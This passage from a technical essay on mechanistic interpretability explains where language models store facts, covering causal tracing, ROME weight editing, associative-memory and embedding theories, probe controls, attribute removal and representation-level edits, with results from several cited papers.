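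Lindsey and colleagues include the error in their circuit diagrams as separate nodes so that the substitute model matches the original on the prompt being studied, but they can't interpret these nodes. They also copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the diagram does not show why attention takes information from "Dallas" rather than another word. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and present the Dallas circuit as one of the successes.

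Chanin and colleagues likewise add the error back before they switch features off, which keeps the SAE's mistakes from changing the model's answers. But a fact can then reach the later layers through the error without appearing in any feature. If the "American" feature is off at a person's name, the nationality may be absent from the vector, absorbed into a feature for that person, or left in the error. Probing *x*, *x̂* and the error separately could help tell these cases apart.

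A larger dictionary might capture more of the error, but perhaps not all of it. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues, which found that some SAE error cannot be decomposed linearly. If that holds for the vectors at names, no sum of a few fixed directions would capture everything a model represents there.

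## Whether the facts are stored in the vectors or in the weights that write them

A model discards its vectors after each prompt, so the facts it holds must be stored in its weights, and the neuron view and the linear view can both be right about the same fact. Researchers still disagree about which weights store a fact and how much of it is already in the vector when later layers use it.

The embedding table, which holds a vector for each token, also consists of weights. If "France" is a single token, training can store facts about France directly in its row. "Barack Obama" has no row of its own, and the row for "Obama" is also used for Michelle Obama. Attention and the MLPs therefore have to build the vectors for most people from the parts of their names.

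### What one neuron can add

The opening section imagined a neuron that detects "Barack Obama" and writes his nationality and office together. Suppose its output vector also includes his birthplace:

*v* = 3*n* + 2*p* + *h*

where *n*, *p* and *h* are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "American", "president" and "born in Hawaii". With an activation of 1, the neuron raises the readouts along these directions by 3, 2 and 1, so three linear maps can each read a different fact.

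If a model works this way, switching the neuron off should damage all three facts together, because the neuron's activation multiplies the whole of *v*.

Editing a fact successfully doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in the weights we changed. In the example, we could make the model treat Obama as French by replacing 3*n* with 3*f* in the neuron's output vector, where *f* is the direction for "French". We could also leave the neuron alone and have a different layer add 3*f* − 3*n* at his name. Because the stream is a sum, later layers would receive the same vector in both cases, provided that the layers in between didn't react to the difference.

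### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the vectors that matter most when GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenters save all its internal vectors.
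2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the last run, they corrupt the name again but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs is the indirect effect of the restored vector.

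Across the 1,000 facts Meng and colleagues tested, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what the MLPs had added at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then restored the vector from a low layer but held the MLPs above it at their corrupted outputs, and the restored vector lost its effect. When they restored a vector from a higher layer, its effect hardly depended on the MLPs above it. This suggests that the low-layer vector identifies the subject, and that the middle MLPs have to act on it before the rest of the model can use it to answer. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

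### Rewriting a fact

Tracing tests activations, so Meng and colleagues tested the weights separately by editing them with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes one MLP's second weight matrix, *W*, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. If the key *k* is the vector of the neurons' activations at the last token of a name, the MLP adds *Wk* to the residual stream at that token.

To edit a fact about one subject, ROME first finds the subject's key *k*\*, averaged over 50 short random texts that end in the name. It then searches for a vector *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer when the MLP outputs it at the name. The search also keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original, so that the rest of what the model knows about the subject survives. Finally, ROME changes the matrix to

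*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*C* records how the neurons' activations vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For a different subject with key *k*, the output changes by Λ times (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*, which is small if the two keys have little in common beyond what most keys share.

This treats the MLP as one memory with distributed keys, whereas the knowledge-neuron method edits a few output vectors. Meng and colleagues compared the two on 7,500 false statements that they wanted GPT-2 XL to adopt:

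| Method | New answer beats the true one | Same, for paraphrases | True answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

One example involves area of work, a relation close to occupation. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

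The scores only require the new answer to be more likely than the true one, which is easier than making it the model's top answer. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that each edit works in one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This fits the failures Niu and colleagues found when they edited Canada's capital.

Edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Tracing had identified the same location, and Meng and colleagues took the agreement as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

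### Editing works where tracing finds little

The two methods agreed on average, but they may still disagree about particular facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If an edit has to replace the stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing finds that fact.

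The tracing effect barely helped predict how well a ROME edit would work. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding each fact's tracing effect at that layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect, with a correlation of −0.13.

A ceiling effect might explain part of this. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning and a method that spreads the edit over several layers, and they tested each method on other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Averaged over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance, leaving 41.5% that tracing could have helped explain. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.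 It helped most when the task used the same noisy names as tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can then override what the other layers contribute, much as adding 3*f* − 3*n* anywhere before the readout would change the nationality the model gives for Obama. This is only a hypothesis, and they find it surprising because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

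ROME's success shows that an MLP's weights can supply a fact at the name, but not that those weights supplied the original fact. The evidence from tracing about token position is stronger. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the name's last token, and attention-blocking experiments by Geva and colleagues point to the same token.

### How one model looks up an athlete's sport

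Neither method explains how an MLP gets from a name to a fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out neuron by neuron for a single relation, the sport an athlete plays. They tested Pythia 2.8B on 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. The model gave each athlete's correct sport a probability above 50%.

The team first simplified the model to three stages. Layers 0 and 1 bring the parts of the name together at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2–6 look up the sport. Attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, then copy the sport to the end of the prompt. This last stage is almost perfectly linear. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear map built from that head's weights and the model's scoring matrix, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

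The same map could decode the sport at the name with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. It worked nearly as well when the input contained only the name, with no hint that a question about sport would follow.

The lookup itself cannot be linear. After the first stage, the vector for a two-part name is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname. For any linear readout of such sums,

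score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real basketball players get a high score for basketball, at least one of the invented players must get one too. To avoid this, the MLPs have to respond to the combination of names.

Google DeepMind's team began with the simplest way to do this. A neuron that computes ReLU(*michael* + *jordan* − 1), where each term is 1 if that name is present and 0 otherwise, is active only when both are. On this hypothesis, many neurons each recognise certain full names directly and write all the facts about those people, as in the Obama example above. The team tested three of its predictions:

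- The five MLPs should work independently. In fact, cutting the connections between them did significant damage, so later MLPs use what earlier ones produce.
- A neuron that matters for one fact about a person should matter for the others. The team switched off the neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated from one fact to the next. The one moderate correlation was between two years, those of his NBA draft and his Olympic appearance.
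- The neurons that affect the answer directly should do the combining themselves. But typically only about 23% of their special response to a full name came from their own nonlinearity. The rest was already in their input.

A single neuron can in principle write several attributes at once, and the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B seem to have a similar effect. But in Pythia, different facts about the same person mostly depend on different neurons, which limits how far we can generalise.

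The next hypothesis was that early MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique code (a "hash"), so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike, and later MLPs look up facts from the code. If the early MLPs only scrambled names, a probe for sport would perform at chance on their output, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers. The early MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which a scrambler with no information about the athletes would not do. However, the MLPs did break up the additive structure of the names, so a weaker version of the hypothesis could still be right.

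One neuron, number 6,045 in layer 5, distinguished baseball players fairly clearly. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random player of another sport 89% of the time. Holding it at its average activation lowered the typical probability of the right answer for baseball players from about 85% to 75%. The neuron partly amplifies information already in the residual stream, and it also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links". At best, it contributes to one attribute of many people, so it doesn't record which people play baseball.

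The team says that it "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the lookup. These five MLPs have about 50,000 neurons, and the team had only 1,500 facts to test them with. Memorised facts may also have no rule connecting them, since knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict anyone else's. Without such a rule, there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find.

### Weights as an associative memory

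Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, describe a kind of storage that would look just as opaque at the level of neurons. Give each subject *x* a random vector *eₓ* of length 1, and each answer *y* a random vector *u_y* of length 1. If *f*(*x*) is the right answer for *x*, a single matrix can store all the facts:

*W* = Σ *u_f(x)* *eₓ*ᵀ

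Multiplying it by the vector of one subject, *z*, gives

*We_z* = *u_f(z)* + Σ (*eₓ*·*e_z*) *u_f(x)*

where the sum runs over all the other subjects. The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference.

A rough calculation shows how much interference to expect. In *d* dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√*d*. Scoring a wrong answer involves two such products, so each of the *N* facts contributes about 1/*d*, with a random sign, and the total interference is about √*N*/*d*. With *d* = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, the interference is about 0.1, while the right answer scores about 1. Perpendicular vectors would avoid interference, but a 1,000-dimensional space has room for only 1,000 of them. If some noise is acceptable, the matrix can store nearly *d*² facts (up to logarithmic factors), which is proportional to its number of weights.

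This assumes that every subject has a different answer, which is far from true for nationality. If 5,000 of the people are American, their terms all point along the vector for "American". A French person's score for "American" then contains noise of about √5,000/√1,000, or 2.2, which is larger than the score for the correct answer. Nichani and colleagues note that a plain matrix may store only about *d* facts when many subjects share an answer.

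An MLP can do better because its nonlinearity can raise each dot product to a power. Cubing an overlap of 0.03 gives about 0.00003, so even thousands of such terms hardly matter. But in their design for a whole transformer, the number of neurons still has to grow with the number of facts that share an answer.

The neurons in the MLP construction have random input vectors, and each output vector is a weighted sum of the answers for all the subjects. No neuron stands for a person or a fact, yet the network recalls every fact correctly. If trained models store facts in a similar way, a search for knowledge neurons would find contributions spread across the neurons, with no clear unit for any one fact.

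Nichani and colleagues also trained small one-layer transformers on made-up facts. Each prompt contained a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens. They illustrate this format with countries as subjects and "president" and "capital" as relations. The number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights. Attention weights and MLP weights could partly substitute for each other, so the task doesn't require the facts to be stored in the MLPs.

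During training, the models first learned which answers fit a relation and only later which answer belongs to which subject. At this intermediate stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a random capital. Nichani and colleagues call this a form of hallucination, but have observed this stage only in these small models.

Similar people tend to have similar vectors, so the vectors for real names aren't random. *MLPs are Hebbians* extends the theory to this case and finds that capacity falls as the subject and answer vectors become more clustered. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) shows that ordinary training of a one-layer model can also reach the best possible capacity under certain conditions, so researchers don't have to design this kind of storage by hand.

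### Embeddings as sums of attributes

In that theory, a subject's vector is an arbitrary label, and the matrices store all the facts about the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues analyse the opposite case, in which training can adjust the subject's vector. The vector can then contain the facts, and a small MLP only has to select the one that answers the prompt.

Suppose a subject's embedding has one block of coordinates per relation, and Obama's is (1, 0 | 1, 1), where (1, 0) is the code for "American" and (1, 1) is the code for "president". If the prompt is about his nationality, the model adds (0, 0 | −2, −2), which gives (1, 0 | −1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0 | 0, 0), which leaves only his nationality. To select his office, the model instead adds −2 to both coordinates of the first block. The same few neurons work for everyone because they depend only on the relation.

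Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding of dimension

*d* = 6*R* log *N* + 1

is enough for *N* subjects and *R* relations. Each relation needs its own block, which accounts for the factor *R*. Within a block, the codes for *N* different answers must be nearly perpendicular. Because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, a number of dimensions proportional to log *N* is enough. Going from 4,000 subjects to 16 million, the square of that number, only doubles the length of each embedding.

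Storing the facts still takes many parameters. The embedding table has a row for every subject, so its total size is proportional to *N* times *R* log *N*. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar in both theories. Their construction moves the stored facts from the MLP to the embedding table, which also consists of weights.

To test where training stores facts, one experiment trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. Each relation matched the subjects at random with answers from one shared list, so the model had no patterns to exploit. A control run froze the subjects' embeddings at their random starting values, which forces the model to store the facts in its other weights.

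The model needed only 128 dimensions for all 16 relations when the embeddings were trainable, but 512 when they were frozen. The gap widened with the number of subjects, *N*. With trainable embeddings, the smallest workable dimension grew like log *N*. With frozen ones, it grew roughly in proportion to *N* if the MLP's width stayed fixed, or to √*N* if the width grew with the dimension. Both frozen rates are what one would expect if the number of weights outside the embedding table has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

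Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps that could read every relation almost perfectly from the trained embeddings, even for subjects left out of the fitting. On the frozen embeddings, the maps performed at chance. The researchers also made the smallest change to a subject's embedding that would replace one attribute according to the maps. The model gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its answers for the others, so this network does use the information the maps read.

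In the most direct test of where the facts are stored, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced them all. They froze the trained MLP, randomly rematched subjects and answers, and used the linear maps to calculate embeddings that should encode the new facts. The MLP would have failed if it had memorised the old facts, but it answered with what they call "substantial accuracy" without further training (they give no figure in the text). In the control with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave results near chance.

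It is less clear why training produces this arrangement. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, published in 2025, compares the two kinds of storage in small models that memorise the connections in a graph. Trainable embeddings took on the graph's structure even in narrow models that could still memorise every connection, though more slowly, with their embeddings frozen. So the structure can appear even when a model has room for the other kind of storage.

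### Errors when the embeddings are too small

The two theories also predict different mistakes. If an embedding has too few dimensions to give each relation its own block, the blocks overlap and the MLP can't separate them cleanly. It should then often give a true fact about the subject that doesn't answer the question, such as Obama's birthplace when the prompt asks for his office. Ravfogel and colleagues call this a gating failure. They also expected some "crowding", where the model gives the answer for a subject with a similar embedding, or an answer whose embedding is close to the correct answer's.

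They tested this with 4,096 subjects, 16 relations and embeddings that were too small:

| Embeddings | Dimension | Accuracy | Gating failures, share of errors | Median rank of the right answer when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Trainable | 32 | 13% | 81% | 13 |
| Trainable | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

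If the mistakes were random, only 0.37% of them would be gating failures. The predicted kinds of error and crowding together account for 84–89% of the errors in the three trainable models in the table. The share was lower at either extreme, about 49% with 16 dimensions and 74% with 64. The frozen models made far fewer gating failures at similar accuracy, so the pattern of errors helps distinguish the two kinds of storage.

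Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to hallucinations in which a language model confuses one capital city with another. But that mistake keeps the right relation, so it would count as crowding, which made up only 5–6% of the errors in these three models. Confusing capitals looks more like what Nichani and colleagues describe at an intermediate stage of training. Naming a country's largest city instead of its capital would be a closer parallel to a gating failure. Nobody has yet tested whether pretrained models' mistakes follow this pattern.

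### How the two theories fit together in a real model

In these experiments, each subject is a single token with its own embedding. A language model has no single embedding for "Barack Obama", so it has to compute the sum of attributes from the name. Rohweder and colleagues therefore argue that both mechanisms could operate in pretrained models. Early and middle layers could look up the attributes, as in an associative memory, and the geometric theory would describe the resulting enriched vector, from which later layers select one attribute.

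The athlete experiments fit this combination well. The MLPs in layers 2–6 do a nonlinear lookup that is hard to interpret, and the computation after them is close to linear. The reduction in weights predicted by the geometric theory then applies only to the later layers, because the MLPs that build the vector still need enough weights to store all the facts.

The vector at the name has limited room for answers to questions that combine facts. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?" from the embedding of *x* alone, the model would need a block for every pair of relations. With *R* relations, that makes *R*² blocks, or *Rᵏ* for chains of *k* relations. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model that answers directly needs either very large embeddings or many more weights elsewhere. If it writes down the intermediate answer first, it can look up that person's embedding and continue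 from there. In their experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that did this were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations, while the accuracy of models that answered directly fell sharply as the chains grew longer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas". Some of its later layers presumably did a second lookup, so at least part of the answer came from weights other than those that had added information to the vector at "Dallas".

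The formula for *d*, the capacity measurements, the transfer to new facts and the pattern of errors all come from one-layer models trained on random facts. The tests on pretrained models support only the narrower claim that linear maps can read many attributes from the vectors at names.

### Whether a fact reaches the name depends on the training text

Even if a model has memorised a text that states a fact, the fact may not appear in the vector at the person's name. To study this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Each biography gave a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study, an employer and the city where the person worked. They drew the attributes at random, except that the city depended on the employer. A model therefore could not guess a person's birthplace from the name, as it might guess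 nationality in tests on real people.

They varied only how the training text presented these facts. Some models trained on one biography per person, and others trained on several that had different wording, put the sentences in random order, or used the full name in place of "he" or "she".

A second paper in the series, also from 2023, measures the effect on question answering. The models read everyone's biography, then learned to answer questions about some of the people. On questions about the rest, models that had seen five differently worded and reordered biographies per person were right more than 96.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for those that had seen only one. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, also describes varied text as crucial for acquiring knowledge rather than just memorising.

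Allen-Zhu and Li connect this difference to where the model encodes the attributes. After training on varied biographies, a nearly linear probe can read them at the person's name. Without the variation, the model tends to spread the information over other tokens in the biography. The percentages above measure answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about what a probe could read.

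The order of the sentences may explain this. If the employer always comes after the university, a model can learn to predict the employer from the whole preceding passage and doesn't need that information at the name. When the sentences are shuffled, any attribute may come directly after the name, so it helps to have all of them available there. Well-known politicians appear in many differently worded texts, which should favour having their nationality and office at the name. If the training text mentions someone only once, the model might be able to repeat the sentence without adding either fact to the person's vector.

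The result also depends on when the models see the questions. When the original training included both the biographies and questions about some of the people, the models answered questions about the others with over 85% accuracy, even with only one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test, because the models first learn from the questions which facts they will need to retrieve.

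## Whether the model uses what a linear map can read

A probe can predict people's nationality from their subject vectors even if the model doesn't represent nationality there or doesn't use it to answer questions. The probe can score well without reading anything from the vector, or by reading something correlated with nationality, such as the origin of the name. The vector can also contain nationality while the later layers don't use it and get the answer elsewhere. Ruling out each of these possibilities takes a different kind of test.

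### A constant guess can score 80%

Suppose a sample contains 80 Americans, 10 French people, 5 Germans and 5 Japanese people. A linear readout with a matrix of zeros and a constant that favours "American" is right 80% of the time, though its output doesn't depend on the subject vector. A second readout does use the vector, and it correctly classifies 60 of the Americans, 8 of the French, 4 of the Germans and 4 of the Japanese. Its overall accuracy, the usual measure, is only 76%. Averaging the accuracies for the four countries instead gives the constant readout 25% and the second readout about 79%.

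*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports figures for BERT that need the same correction. Its linear probe labelled words by type of entity, such as person or place, with 94% accuracy, and by part of speech with 92% accuracy. Always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for entity type, but only 32% of the time for part of speech. The probe therefore improves on a constant guess by 7 points for entity type and 61 for part of speech.

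### Probes that memorise

A probe can also beat the constant guess by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. They used ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, and a part-of-speech task with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

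| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict the real part-of-speech tags equally well, but the large nonlinear probe learns random tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech in any convenient form. The linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence, though that probe also learned 71.2% of the random tags.

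Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Differences in probe accuracy between layers might therefore partly reflect how easily the probe can tell subjects apart.

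*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag. The best solution to such a task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. That accuracy fell substantially when the experimenters replaced the trained model with a random one, so it also depends on the model's vectors.

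For facts about people, a simpler protection against memorising is to test the probe only on people who are absent from the training set. Memorising helps in Hewitt and Liang's setup because the same words occur in the training and test texts. If the two sets share no people, no probe can be expected to predict random labels better than a constant guess does. The probe's margin over always guessing the most common answer then serves most of the purpose of selectivity.

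Even when the people are separated, however, their names can overlap, so a probe can still guess Sweden for any new person called Sven. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem, because its probes predict success or failure from a model's internal states and could do this by learning only which positions in the text have high success rates. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but makes the individual labels random. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

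The same design would work for nationality. One could shuffle the nationalities among people whose names suggest the same country and retrain the probe. A probe that relied on names would do just as well on the shuffled labels, so only a drop in accuracy would be evidence that the probe reads information about individuals.

Keeping some answers out of the training set also helps. The probes of Ravfogel and colleagues rank every token in the vocabulary, so they could in principle predict a country absent from the training set, which a classifier with one output per training country cannot do. If such a probe ranked "Peru" first for Peruvians after training on none, it would have learned how subject vectors relate to country names in general, rather than a separate pattern for each country.

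### The direction to read and the direction to change

None of these controls tests whether later layers use the information. One way to test this is to change the vector along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answer changes, but the best direction for reading an attribute isn't always the right one for changing it.

Suppose nationality is the first coordinate of a vector and office is the sum of both coordinates. The readout direction for nationality is then (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) raises nationality by 1 but also raises office by 1. To change nationality alone, we have to add (1, −1), which leaves the sum unchanged.

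Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a general rule for the vector from which a model predicts the next token. The direction that changes a concept must have a positive dot product with that concept's own readout and a dot product of zero with the readout of every concept that can vary independently of it. They also warn that a trained probe can pick up correlated concepts. If French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could include some of the direction for "male". Similarly, a probe for "American" trained mostly on politicians might partly detect political office, and an edit along its direction could change both nationality and office.

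### Removing an attribute

Elazar and colleagues tested use by removing a property from the vectors and measuring what the model could no longer do. If *w* is the direction that a probe has learned, the projection

*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*) *w*

removes everything that *x* contains along *w*. For the four people in the opening section, the nationality direction is (1, 1). The American president (2, 0) and the French president (0, −2) both become (1, −1), and the two non-presidents both become (−1, 1). Nobody's nationality is readable any longer, but everyone's office is.

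This works because the direction is exactly right. If the probe had been trained only on American presidents at (2, 0) and French non-presidents at (−2, 0), it would have learned (1, 0) as the direction for nationality. Projecting that out would move both groups to (0, 0), erasing the information about office as well as nationality. If the model then failed at questions about nationality, we could not tell which of the two losses caused the failure.

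Real attributes usually occupy many directions, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure. They trained a probe, projected out its directions, trained a new probe on what was left, and continued until the latest probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of that of the constant guess. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They applied this to BERT's final vectors, which have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. Before any removal, BERT predicted it 94% of the time.

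| Property | Constant guess | Probe | Directions removed | Correct words after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Entity type | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The clearest results are for part of speech and entity type, where removing the property did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them left almost nothing of the vector, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

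High probe accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses the information the probe finds. A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They suggest that earlier layers may have already used the information, so the result applies only to the end of the model. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the information hurt BERT's predictions.

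The method removes only what a linear probe can find. If removal has no effect, the model might not use the property, or it might use a nonlinear form that survived. Repeated projection can also remove far more than it needs to, as it did for grammatical relations. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues published a successor called LEACE, which calculates in one step the smallest change that leaves every linear classifier no better than a constant guess. LEACE removes less unrelated information, but it still removes whatever part of a correlated attribute helps to predict the target.

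For a fact about a person, replacing the attribute in the model's internal representation is more informative than erasing it. If the model fails after Obama's nationality is erased, the erasure may simply have broken something. Damage is a less likely explanation if replacing "American" with "French" makes the model answer "French".

### Inverting the map to change an answer

Hernandez and colleagues made such replacements with the LRE, the linear map that they had derived from the model's own derivatives. Take Miles Davis, whose subject vector *s* leads to the output vector *o* for "trumpet", and Cat Stevens, whose vector *s*′ leads to *o*′ for "guitar". If the LRE describes both correctly,

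*o* = β*Ws* + *b*

*o*′ = β*Ws*′ + *b*

Subtracting one from the other removes the constant and leaves *o*′ − *o* = β*W*(*s*′ − *s*). Solving for the difference between the two musicians gives the change to make:

Δ*s* = (1/β) *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

In practice this change was too small to work well, so Hernandez and colleagues left out the factor 1/β, making Δ*s* 2.25 times as large for GPT-J. The derivation therefore gives only the direction of the edit.

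They also inverted *W* using only its largest singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions. A full inverse divides by every singular value, and dividing by the tiny ones amplifies noise. Suppose *W* multiplies one coordinate by 2 and another by 0.01, and we want to change the output by (1, 0), but noise makes it (1, 0.02). The full inverse gives an input change of (0.5, 2), which is mostly noise. Ignoring the tiny singular value gives (0.5, 0). In their tests, edits improved as they kept more singular values, up to about 256, and then got worse.

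The edit changes only the vector at the last token of the name, at one layer. It succeeds if the first token of the new answer becomes the model's top prediction, and Hernandez and colleagues call the success rate *causality*. Causality averaged 0.81 with the best layer and number of singular values for each relation. It was 0.94 for a country's capital and 0.90 for the sport a person plays. For occupation, the relation closest to political office, it was between 0.55 and 0.58, depending on the wording of the prompt.

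They also replaced *s* with Cat Stevens's real vector *s*′, which sets a practical upper limit on how well such an edit can work because *s*′ contains everything the model normally has at his name. For the relations they plotted, the LRE edit followed this substitution closely from layer to layer. Two cruder replacements, inserting the output vector *o*′ and inserting the token vector for "guitar", did not. So the edit doesn't work just by writing the answer at the position of the name.

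Both the edit and the substitution stop working in deeper layers, often before the LRE stops being faithful. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to leakage, meaning that attention has already read the original subject from earlier layers. A failed edit in late layers is weak evidence that the fact is gone from the vector, as is the LRE's failure there.

If the maps describe what the model does, relations with faithful LREs should also be easy to edit. Across the relations in GPT-J, faithfulness and causality correlate at 0.84, but this figure depends on how Hernandez and colleagues chose the settings. For each relation, they used the layer and number of singular values that gave the best causality. When they chose them for the best faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74. They also set β to 2.25 because it gave the best agreement between the two measures. The correlation was 0.58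 with β = 1 and still 0.30 with β = 0, which makes the map's output the same for every subject. Some of the agreement must therefore come from something other than the matrix, perhaps from differences in how hard the relations are.

For almost every relation, causality was higher than faithfulness. One reason could be that the constant *b* cancels in the derivation, so an LRE with a poor constant can still give a good edit.

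The score also provides little information about side effects. Substituting Cat Stevens's vector should change the nationality as well as the instrument, and producing the new instrument doesn't show whether the LRE edit is any more selective. After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band", which is fluent but doesn't show what birthplace the model would now give for him. Rohweder and colleagues found that the matrices for capitals and largest cities were nearly interchangeable in a newer model, so editing one attribute might well change related ones.

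### Swapping one country for another

If many later computations read the same representation, one change to it should alter several answers at once. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using what they call the Jacobian lens. Like the LRE, it averages the model's derivatives, but it isn't tied to one relation. Let *hₜ* be the residual stream at position *t* in some layer, and let *oₜ′* be the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. The lens for that layer is the matrix

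*J* = mean of ∂*oₜ′* / ∂*hₜ*

where the mean runs over both positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying *J* by the model's scoring matrix gives one direction per token, the lens vector for that token. Adding a little of the lens vector for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" at some point from there on. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate this general tendency from whatever "France" is doing in one particular sentence.

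To swap two concepts, the researchers write the stream vector in terms of their lens vectors. If *f* and *c* are the lens vectors for "France" and "China", and *r* is the part perpendicular to both, the vector might be

*h* = 3*f* + 0.5*c* + *r*

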